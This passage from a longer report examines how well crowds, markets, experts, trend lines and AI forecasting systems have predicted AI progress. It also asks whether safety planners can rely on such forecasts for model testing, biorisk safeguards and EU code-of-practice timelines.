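A platform's average Brier score can improve or worsen without any change in its users' skill, depending on which questions it hosts. A daily market on a coin flip adds a score of 0.25 each time at the obvious forecast of 50%, while a market on whether a 20-sided die will land on one particular number adds less than 0.05 on average at the obvious 5%. For this reason, wasabipesto was reluctant to publish one overall score per platform, calling it "a bit misleading".

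In Servan-Schreiber's comparison, Kalshi's overall score was 0.199. Reweighting Kalshi's subjects to match Hypermind's mix, which has more elections and less sport, improves the score to 0.151 with the same forecasts. The report promotes Hypermind, a play-money exchange, but anyone can repeat this calculation from the category scores it provides.

Average calibration figures have the same weakness. Kalshi's prices differed from how often the events actually happened by 1.6 percentage points on average, over 347,373 contracts. But 88% of those contracts had prices between 45 and 50 cents, mostly because Kalshi repeatedly lists short-term contracts designed to be close to even bets. A few hundred badly priced AI contracts would not noticeably change that average.

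Pooled scores also leave out questions that are still open, so they mostly cover short-term ones. The 41 yes-or-no questions about AI developments on Metaculus had a median length of 77 days. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events.

Date questions, like release contracts, resolve first for events that happen early, so the resolved questions make forecasters look too cautious. By mid-2021, seven of Metaculus's 41 AI date questions had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. Forecasters had also given five of the 41 events at least a 75% chance of happening by then, and only two of those five had happened.

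## Do crowds beat trend lines, experts and AI forecasters?

The median of many forecasts is usually more accurate than one person's forecast, but there is no good evidence that it is more accurate than extending a trend line. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as professional human forecasters across a broad mix of subjects, though hardly anyone has measured how well they forecast AI itself. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

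### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022 to forecast the risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (high-school competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth is the gold-medal result at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025.

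| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying those ratios would make all four together about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. But all four probably happened mostly because language models improved faster than expected. Counted as one observation, they favour the experts by a factor of about three.

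The experts were still far off. They gave olympiad gold an 8.6% chance, which was close to the just under 8% Paul Christiano had given earlier that year and about half of Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate.

### Why the two groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

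The climate questions help explain how the groups could tie overall after such different results on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. In both fields the superforecasters expected less change than the experts, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. The overall tie is therefore a poor guide to which group forecasts AI better.

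Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift a typical forecaster above roughly five in six of the others. It works because people's individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but mistakes that everyone shares remain. If everyone's forecast has the same error b, plus a personal error that typically has size s, then the average of n forecasts has an expected squared error of

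b² + s²/n.

Suppose all forecasters share an error of 20 points on a benchmark, and each also has an independent error that is typically 20 points. One person will typically miss by 28 points, and the average of 100 people will still miss by about 20, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error. Both groups in the tournament gave low probabilities to all four AI results, so they probably had a large shared error, which a bigger crowd would not have fixed.

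Participants' accuracy on the resolved three-year forecasts also did not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The institute found almost no correlation between that accuracy and participants' estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

### How good is a trend line?

Individual forecasters in the tournament, both superforecasters and experts, failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. There is weak evidence that the median forecast did slightly better than the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

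The institute gives two reasons why the simple rules did well. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities whose trends continued, and many others were about unlikely events that did not happen. Questions about unlikely events can make a no-change rule look better than it is. Suppose ten questions are each about a disaster with a 3% chance of happening. A well-informed forecaster says 3% every time, and the rule says 0%. There is a 74% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect score and beats the forecaster. The forecaster would do better over many such sets of questions, but a single tournament provides only one.

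Neither reason applies to AI benchmarks, whose scores have changed quickly. The institute's summary doesn't give a separate score for the trend line on AI questions, so it is unclear whether the trend line would have beaten the experts on those questions. Three later forecasts allow a rough comparison.

| Question | Trend line | Human forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 release date | October 2027 (average gap between models) | March 2027 (Metaculus, 11 months before launch) | September 2026 |
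| Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (trend since 2019) or over 6 hours (recent trend) | 3.4 hours (expert panel) | About 14 hours at the latest growth rate |
| Longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Just under 20 hours (long-run trend) | 24 hours (Ajeya Cotra) | About 40 hours by September |

All the trend lines underestimated progress because it sped up. Metaculus forecasters and Cotra were more accurate than the long-run trend, while the expert panel only matched it.

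The second row also shows that a trend line requires judgement about how many years of data to use. In this case, that choice nearly doubled the forecast within eight months. Extending a trend line is also risky near the top of a benchmark's scale, where progress can slow, as it did on SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

When a quantity changes only occasionally, the equivalent of a trend line is a forecast of no change. That forecast was right in 12 of 14 monthly "best AI model" markets on Polymarket, so traders had little room to improve on it.

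### How *AI 2027* graded itself

A few people have published their own detailed forecasts instead of answering other people's questions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best known, describes month by month how AI might progress from 2025 until it surpasses human abilities in 2027.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project compared its own scenario's 2025 predictions with events and concluded that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

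SWE-bench Verified was one of the slower measures. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October, rather than by June as predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The scenario's revenue forecast was much better than the AI Digest survey's, but the scenario came out more than two months after the survey closed.

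The overall figure depends heavily on how the predictions are combined. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average. Treating the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. That choice is reasonable, but making it after seeing the results gives a grader a lot of discretion. The figure for time horizons also depends on the method. Progress was at 104% of the predicted pace, or 66% when measured against the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

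The authors expected reality to be slower than the scenario, so a pace of 65% doesn't mean they were badly wrong. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, but their median dates were later. The scenario also gives no probabilities for its events, so it can't be given a Brier score and compared with a crowd. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, doesn't give probabilities either. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, but whether a 48% hit rate is good depends on how likely those predictions seemed when they were made.

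By August 2026 the scenario looked more accurate. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* put the pace at 70% to 90%, with a central estimate of about 75%. Some of that improvement may have come from the group dropping its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss. The new grading also found clear failures. Public worry about AI had barely changed in a survey, and there was no sign that China had merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

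Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. By their estimate, this important measure was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The estimate is uncertain, since METR's range for the total speed-up at Anthropic ran from 1.3 to 3 times.

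The group had not predicted this in its newer forecasts. In August, even the most aggressive version of its statistical model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Eli Lifland wrote that month that 2030 looked like a better median for the arrival of a superhuman AI programmer than the December 2028 date from an earlier model. By November, Lifland and the rest of the group all expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. The group's February method, which stretched the scenario's remaining timeline to match the slower pace so far, would also have missed the change.

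### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts. They are usually language models inside a program that prompts them to search for news, consider several lines of argument and combine the results into a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast on the common cold that took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources.

Some AI forecasting systems also trade on prediction markets. One startup founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder did not expect to repeat this because the AI had already taken the easy profits. This is the founder's own account, and people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. If such trading is common, market prices already include some AI forecasts, so comparing markets with AI forecasters does not fully separate the two.

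### Parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's own test, draws half its questions from data such as economic statistics and share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

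The institute claimed only parity because the margins of error overlapped. It also warned that the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024. The comparison therefore relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty, and that adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

A bigger complication is that forecasters can see a recent market price when they answer the market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score someone would get by copying that price. The benchmark's index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for difficulty. Higher scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 50.

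| Forecast on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| The benchmark's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price, copied | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the benchmark's own models were barely more accurate than always forecasting 50%. Including the price improved their forecasts enormously, but copying it would have been more accurate still. Cassi's system is far more elaborate than these simple set-ups.

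Dominus then tested 527 entries against the price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were clearly worse and none was clearly better. Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters beat the price, but about two of the remaining entries would do so by luck even if none had any real advantage.

Dominus argues that these two deserve the more lenient test because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is fair for the superforecasters, whom the institute included regardless of their score. But the institute chose Cassi because it topped the leaderboard, which was based largely on the same data, so Cassi's result still needs to be adjusted downward for luck. This doesn't contradict the claim of parity, because the best AI system and the superforecasters can be equally good without either being reliably better than the market.

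An AI forecast can be useful even if it is less accurate than the price. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested a system from the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. It did slightly worse than the market, but a combination of the two did better than the market alone. Suppose a price is typically 10 points away from the right probability and an AI's forecast is 12 points away, with unrelated errors. Their average will typically be off by only

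√(10² + 12²) / 2 = 7.8 points.

The gain disappears if the AI mostly copies the price, because the errors are then the same.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a test in which the AI systems, or bots, can't copy the people they compete against. Ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots, which can't see their answers. For a yes-or-no question that resolves Yes, the score is

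100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

so a negative average means that the professionals did better. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the right answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did. For example, they might say 57% where the professionals said 70%.

The team of top bots averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that it averaged −1.25 in spring 2026. The professionals were still ahead, but with only 99 questions the margin of error ran from −4.9 to +2.4, so the bots may have been slightly better or still noticeably worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported an even smaller gap in the summer, at −0.26.

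Individual professionals did better than that near-tie suggests. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. All 274 bots combined as a team scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten bots, probably because the weaker bots outnumbered the good ones.

The gap between humans and bots has also narrowed in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, ahead of a bot from the company Preseen. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest by August 20. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

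### Can AI systems forecast AI?

There is almost no evidence on whether crowds beat trend lines, experts or AI forecasters on questions about AI. Metaculus's spring tournament included some questions about AI companies, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Metaculus published separate scores for yes-or-no, numeric and multiple-choice questions, but not for AI questions. ForecastBench's headline scores also combine all subjects.

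The individual cases are not encouraging. The six AI models asked about OpenAI's Astra leaned against the name GPT-6, and Claude gave almost no chance to an imminent proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But two cases are weak evidence, and people reported them partly because they were interesting.

General forecasting skill may also transfer poorly to AI. Astral Codex Ten asked two systems for the probability of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, verified by monitoring data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. The author was reluctant to accept such low figures, partly because AI experts had previously outperformed superforecasters on AI. The 2022 tournament supports that claim about experts but does not show that these two forecasts are too low.

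### Which method has the best evidence at which horizon?

| Time before the event | Method with the best evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Real-money markets | Two OpenAI launches |
| About a month | No clear winner between markets and "nothing changes" | 14 monthly changes or non-changes of the leading company |
| About a year | The median of a large survey, checked against the recent trend | Four benchmark percentages in 2025 and time horizons in 2026 |
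| Three years | Domain experts over superforecasters, but both were far too cautious | Four AI results from one tournament |

Markets have an advantage over trend lines in the last few days because traders can react to a leak or an official hint. A year ahead, they have less news to react to. Respondents to the AI Digest survey easily beat a forecast of no change on the 2025 benchmarks, but nobody seems to have scored a trend line on the same benchmarks, so we can't tell whether the crowd did better than a trend line would have. For time horizons in 2026, extrapolating the recent trend was more accurate than the expert panel's median forecast.

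At three years, the choice of forecaster mattered less than the error they all shared. The experts' average of 24.6% was much better than the superforecasters' 9.7%, but anyone relying on either would have been unprepared for most of what happened.

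## Can safety planners rely on these forecasts?

Safety planners can't rely on these forecasts alone for most decisions. Release-date forecasts have become accurate too late for safety work that takes weeks or months. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities have been wrong in both directions. Experts expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on an important test, but they greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners in a real laboratory. Planners can still use such forecasts if they work out how wrong a forecast would have to be to change their decision.

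### How much notice does each decision need?

Testing a new model takes about a month. Developers of the most advanced models can sign a code of practice as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also suggests a 20-business-day public call as one way to find outside evaluators. A company that held the call and then ran the evaluations would need at least eight weeks.

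A company knows its own launch plans, so market prices are mainly useful to outsiders. Suppose an independent group needs 20 working days to prepare a test to run on launch day. If it had aimed for the median date on Manifold's July 2025 ladder, it would have started on July 21 and been 13 working days into preparation when OpenAI launched GPT-5. With Polymarket's mid-August median for GPT-6, it would have been only eight working days in at launch. To be ready for GPT-6, the group had to start by August 6, before traders had set the Polymarket prices.

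Safeguards against misuse probably take months to build, and new laws often take years.

| Decision | Notice needed | Forecasts made about that early |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare a test for a new model | 4–8 weeks | Median launch dates 9 days late for GPT-5 and 16 days late for GPT-6, at 3–4 weeks |
| Build safeguards for a new level of danger | Probably months | 30% for a rise in OpenAI's biological and chemical risk rating that happened within a year |
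| Pass a law, such as one on screening DNA orders | Probably years | After 2030 for a virology threshold that AI had reached by April 2025 |

Safety commitments depend only partly on forecasts. Companies that sign the EU code describe in advance which protections they would need at each level of risk. A test result can then trigger a commitment regardless of the forecasts, but forecasts still matter because the protections have to be ready by then.

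### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

Besides benchmark scores, the AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of four dangers by the end of 2025. OpenAI then rated each danger low, medium, high or critical. Epoch AI gives these median forecasts:

| Danger | Change | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
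| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The three forecasts that can be scored have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Three related questions about one company are too few to show that the respondents were bad at this kind of forecasting.

The timing is a bigger problem for planners. Binksmith and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini model reached the medium level for autonomy, and its Deep Research tool the medium level for cybersecurity, before the company replaced its framework in April. The survey had closed on January 20, so anyone who took "60% by December" to mean that there was plenty of time would have had less than three months.

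The 30% forecast was low partly because of how respondents judged the threshold. A model could reach the high level either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a threat. Many respondents argued that the first would be hard, and Epoch AI agrees. But the second alone was enough, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met it.

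Resolving that question as "yes" took some judgement. In May 2025 the survey's organisers expected to leave it unresolved, because OpenAI's new framework tracked biological and chemical risks differently. The outcome also depends on how OpenAI classifies its own models. In its 2026 safety document *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, OpenAI writes that it is "treating this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, which could describe either a precaution or a firm finding.

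Few people forecast these ratings on Metaculus. *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), on the chemical and biological rating, had nine forecasters, and the equivalent questions had eight for cybersecurity and six for autonomy. The Community Prediction on the chemical and biological question was 40%, and a later copy shows 10%. The fall may reflect the change of framework more than any change in the danger, but a planner who saw only the number could not have known which.

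OpenAI's own forecast was better than the survey respondents'. Before it released o3, the company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the high threshold soon. The comparison is unfair to the respondents, because OpenAI had seen its own test results and was writing after the survey had closed. But it suggests that planners should ask companies for test results before they ask a crowd for probabilities.

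Forecasts that depend on a company's own scale also become useless if the company changes the scale. This happened when OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) left out persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including restrictions on political campaigning. One critique, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that a company needs to track risks "long before they become problems". A planner can avoid some of this problem by tying the question to a test that the company doesn't control.

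### The virology test and the laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. According to its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on an outside test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

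Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The two risk figures show how unlikely an early crossing must have seemed. If p is the chance of AI reaching the threshold by early 2026, the date in the scenario, and r is the risk if it doesn't, then

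0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r.

Since r can't be negative, p can be at most 20%. This limit holds for one person who gave both answers, but it doesn't necessarily hold for the medians of a group. An expert with these views who learned about o3 should have raised their estimate of the risk up to fivefold, unless the early result made them doubt the test.

There were reasons to doubt it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that AI systems quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind. The virology test had stayed difficult for longer than most, but answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying one out.

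The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some of them to use AI models from summer 2025 as well as the internet. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with forecasts from 77 people.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
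|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages represent five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it. These numbers are too small to rule out that AI helped somewhat, but they do rule out a success rate near 27%. Superforecasters made the most accurate forecasts and virologists the least accurate, whereas in the 2022 tournament domain experts had forecast AI benchmarks more accurately than superforecasters.

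Forecasters underestimated AI on the test but overestimated it in the laboratory. A planner who adjusted every AI forecast to expect progress sooner would have made the laboratory forecast less accurate. The trial used models available in mid-2025, so it is also a poor guide to current ones.

### When is it worth preparing?

A planner doesn't need a perfect forecast to make the right decision. Suppose preparing costs C, and being unprepared would cause an extra loss L if the danger arrives. Not preparing has an expected cost of p × L, where p is the chance of the danger arriving, so it is worth preparing when

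p > C / L.

L includes only the loss that preparation would avoid. If safeguards would prevent two thirds of a $150 million loss, L is $100 million.

Suppose the forecast is 10% but the true chance is 40%. If L is $100 million, the effect of that error depends on how much it costs to prepare.

| Cost of preparing | Decision at 10% | Decision at 40% | Expected cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
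| $5 million | Prepare | Prepare | None |
| $20 million | Don't prepare | Prepare | $20 million |
| $60 million | Don't prepare | Don't prepare | None |

In the middle row, the planner saves $20 million but faces an expected loss of $40 million. The error makes no difference in the other two rows, because 10% and 40% are on the same side of C / L. So it makes sense to check whether any plausible correction would move a forecast across C / L before arguing about whether it should be 10% or 15%.

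A Brier score doesn't capture this, because it penalizes a forecast of 10% when the true probability is 40% exactly as much as the reverse. In the middle row, forecasting 40% when the true probability is 10% would cost only $10 million on average, because the planner would spend $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. The forecaster with the best Brier score may not be the most useful one to a planner who has more to lose from being unprepared than from preparing unnecessarily.

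Even very low probabilities can matter when the possible loss is extreme. In January 2026, Cotra estimated a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems by the end of the year, though she thought that most likely "nothing too crazy" would happen. Preparing could still make sense if it cost less than one two-hundredth of the loss it would avoid. But nobody can check whether 0.5% should have been 0.05% or 5%. Superforecasters' and experts' accuracy on three-year questions also had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe.

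### How to hedge against a known lean

If a group's forecasts have consistently been too low, a planner can raise the odds before applying the rule. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Tripling them gives 1 to 3, or 25%, which is enough to justify the $20 million preparation.

Planners seldom know how biased a forecast is, or even in which direction. Suppose a planner thinks a forecast of 10% may be right, but that there is a chance w that the true probability is 40%. Their own probability is then 10% + 30% × w. If preparing is worthwhile above 20%, they should prepare when w is more than one third.

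One in three seems easy to justify for expert panels' forecasts of benchmark scores. Late in 2025, LEAP's median expert forecast that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. That took only five correct answers out of 15, so luck may have played a part, but an expert panel had again expected a result years later than it came. The case for one in three is much weaker for forecasts of practical effects, such as those in the laboratory trial.

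The simplest way to hedge a date forecast is to plan for an earlier date than the median. Under the rule, planners should be ready by the time the cumulative probability exceeds C / L. If that ratio is 25%, the date to plan for is the forecast's lower quartile. In October 2025, Metaculus's lower quartile for GPT-6 was September 26, 2026. A planner who used that date would have been ready 23 days late, compared with 187 days late using the median.

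Planners can also hedge by splitting the work. Suppose a planner can spend $2 million now on groundwork, such as recruiting testers and writing procedures, and put off spending the other $18 million until a clear warning appears. If a warning always comes in time, but also appears in 20% of cases where the danger never arrives, the groundwork is worthwhile whenever p is above 6.5%, compared with 20% for doing everything at once. A forecast of 10% would therefore be enough to justify starting the groundwork.

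The advantage depends on how often the warning comes in time. If half the warnings come too late, the groundwork is justified only at a probability of about 13% or higher, so the 10% forecast is no longer enough. A market price that becomes reliable three days before a launch could give enough warning to a planner who has reduced the remaining work to two days, though part of that late accuracy may come from insiders.

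### Who uses forecasts in safety planning?

The clearest example of a forecast that led to action came from OpenAI, the company building the models. On June 18, 2025, its executives said they expected forthcoming models to reach a high level of biological risk, and that the company was stepping up testing as a result (Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025)). OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published the same day, describes adding safeguards and announces a biodefence summit for July.

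The EU code goes further by making forecasts part of a company's safety framework. For each major risk with defined levels, a company that signs must estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. The code lets companies consider "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". METR (2025) published a template for such frameworks that includes a section on estimated timelines to higher levels.

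At its third meeting, a taskforce of companies that signed the code considered combining their estimates into one view for the whole industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Pooling would use information that outside forecasters lack, but it would not remove an error that all the companies share. Each company may also have a commercial reason to prefer a late date.

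Governments seem to rely more on measured trends. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete unaided is doubling roughly every eight months. If a safeguard takes six months to build, a planner should design it for tasks about 1.7 times as long as today's, or about 2.8 times as long if the doubling time fell to four months. Estimating this growth is more manageable than predicting the day a company will release its next model.

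The EU may lack the staff to use forecasts well. When the code was published, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the EU's AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development and think about what it meant for the office's work. They recommended creating a foresight unit.

No company or government seems to have published an example of adding a safeguard or testing a model sooner because of a prediction-market price. Some may have done so privately, but without a public record, outsiders can't judge whether it helped.

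### Are public markets useful for this at all?

The most detailed case for doubt is an essay in Asterisk. Its author set up Google's current internal prediction market, was chief technology officer of Metaculus, and is a self-described optimist about prediction markets. The author argues that public markets can monitor known risks but don't detect new ones, because a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders. They also find the AI markets too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation.

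Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19 are a discouraging precedent. In 2021 the exchange offered the kind of market experts had recommended, with weekly questions about cases and vaccinations, but trading averaged only $8,000 per market. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed a threshold, and cases then exceeded it. No hospital system or government agency seems to have adopted the forecasts.

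The essay also gives the best evidence that forecasts can help people make decisions. Its author learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus in February 2020 and cancelled a trip that would have left them stranded. In June 2025, prediction markets gave a 58% chance of US strikes on Iran within the week when the bombers were already on their way and many Middle East experts were dismissing the idea. The author counted 2,821 contracts for monitoring risks, with $3.8 billion in trading, and thinks energy traders and shipping companies benefit from the contracts about wars. Public odds can also give people a shared starting point for a decision, unlike a private answer from a chatbot.

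These successes were on subjects that many people were already following and whose outcomes were soon clear. Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities are more like the COVID-19 contracts, which were technical, slow to resolve and dull to bet on. But a forecast that nobody uses may still be useful. Nobody had to act on Kalshi's case numbers in 2021, whereas companies that sign the EU code now have to produce timelines. If someone offered them better questions, these companies could become the customers that earlier markets lacked.

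Traders and forecasters have so far focused mostly on AI companies and their products. Asterisk counted $25 million in trading on which companies would have the top models. (Polymarket's monthly contracts alone had drawn about $202 million by October 2026, but Asterisk's data ended in March and excluded contracts it judged useless.) On Metaculus, 1,229 people forecast when OpenAI would announce GPT-5, but only nine forecast whether OpenAI's models would reach the high level for chemical and biological risk. Exchanges have little reason to change this, since they host such markets for people who enjoy betting. A funder who wants forecasts of hazards will probably have to pay forecasters directly.

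### Could using the forecasts spoil them?

If a market price can trigger a safety measure, people affected by the measure have a reason to move the price. In the thinly traded GPT-5.5 contract, $930 was enough to move the price by five points. Suppose a regulator required extra testing whenever the price of a hazard contract exceeded 20%, and the price stood at 25%. With equally thin trading, pushing it down to 15% would take less than $2,000, far less than a delayed launch could cost. Other traders could profit by pushing it back up, but only if enough of them were watching. On a Metaculus question with nine forecasters, a handful of new accounts could move the median without spending any money.

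Bets can also affect the people who decide the outcome. An employee who helps set a model's risk rating could bet on a particular rating and then have a financial reason to argue for it. No such case is publicly known.

Forecasts about competitors carry a different danger because some companies' frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover what a company may do if a competitor deploys a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. If a company invoked one because of a high market price on a rival's launch, a rumour that raised the price could lead the company to weaken its safeguards. Requiring the rival to have released the system first would avoid this.

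### Asking what a safeguard would change

A planner can't tell from an unconditional forecast of harm alone whether to act. A low probability of an AI-assisted epidemic may mean that the danger is small, or that forecasters expect someone to prevent it. Question writers try to separate these two explanations by asking conditional questions, such as "If governments require DNA companies to screen orders, how likely is an epidemic?"

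Experts in the biorisk study gave a median estimate of 1.25% for the annual risk of an epidemic if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the difference is 850 expected deaths a year, which a planner can compare with the cost of the measures. Nobody can check these estimates directly, since most years would pass without an epidemic at either level of risk.

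Markets have an extra problem with such questions. A conditional contract refunds all bets if its condition isn't met, so its price reflects both the policy's effect and the circumstances in which governments adopt it. Suppose screening always halves the risk of an epidemic, and that high and low danger are equally likely.

| | Risk without screening | Risk with screening | Chance that governments adopt it |
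|---|---|---|---|
| High danger | 2% | 1% | 80% |
| Low danger | 0.2% | 0.1% | 20% |

If governments adopt screening, the danger is probably high, and the average risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 0.82%. If they don't, the danger is probably low, and the average risk is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.56%. Even perfectly accurate prices would therefore make screening look harmful, although it halves the risk at either level of danger. The biorisk study reduced this problem by asking about safeguards within a fixed scenario. Metaculus has also tried conditional questions, but Asterisk reports that the people who might use the answers have not adopted them.

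The questions about the laboratory trial had a more practical design, because they were conditional on a result due within months. Before the forecasters knew the outcome, the researchers asked them how different results would change their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. In a later survey, the researchers asked about a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median estimate of the risk was 0.7% if AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, and 1.3% if half the participants succeeded. A planner could use such estimates to decide in advance which safeguard each result should trigger.

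Even then, people may disagree about what a result means. After Parry and colleagues told forecasters that AI had given novices no measurable help, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.
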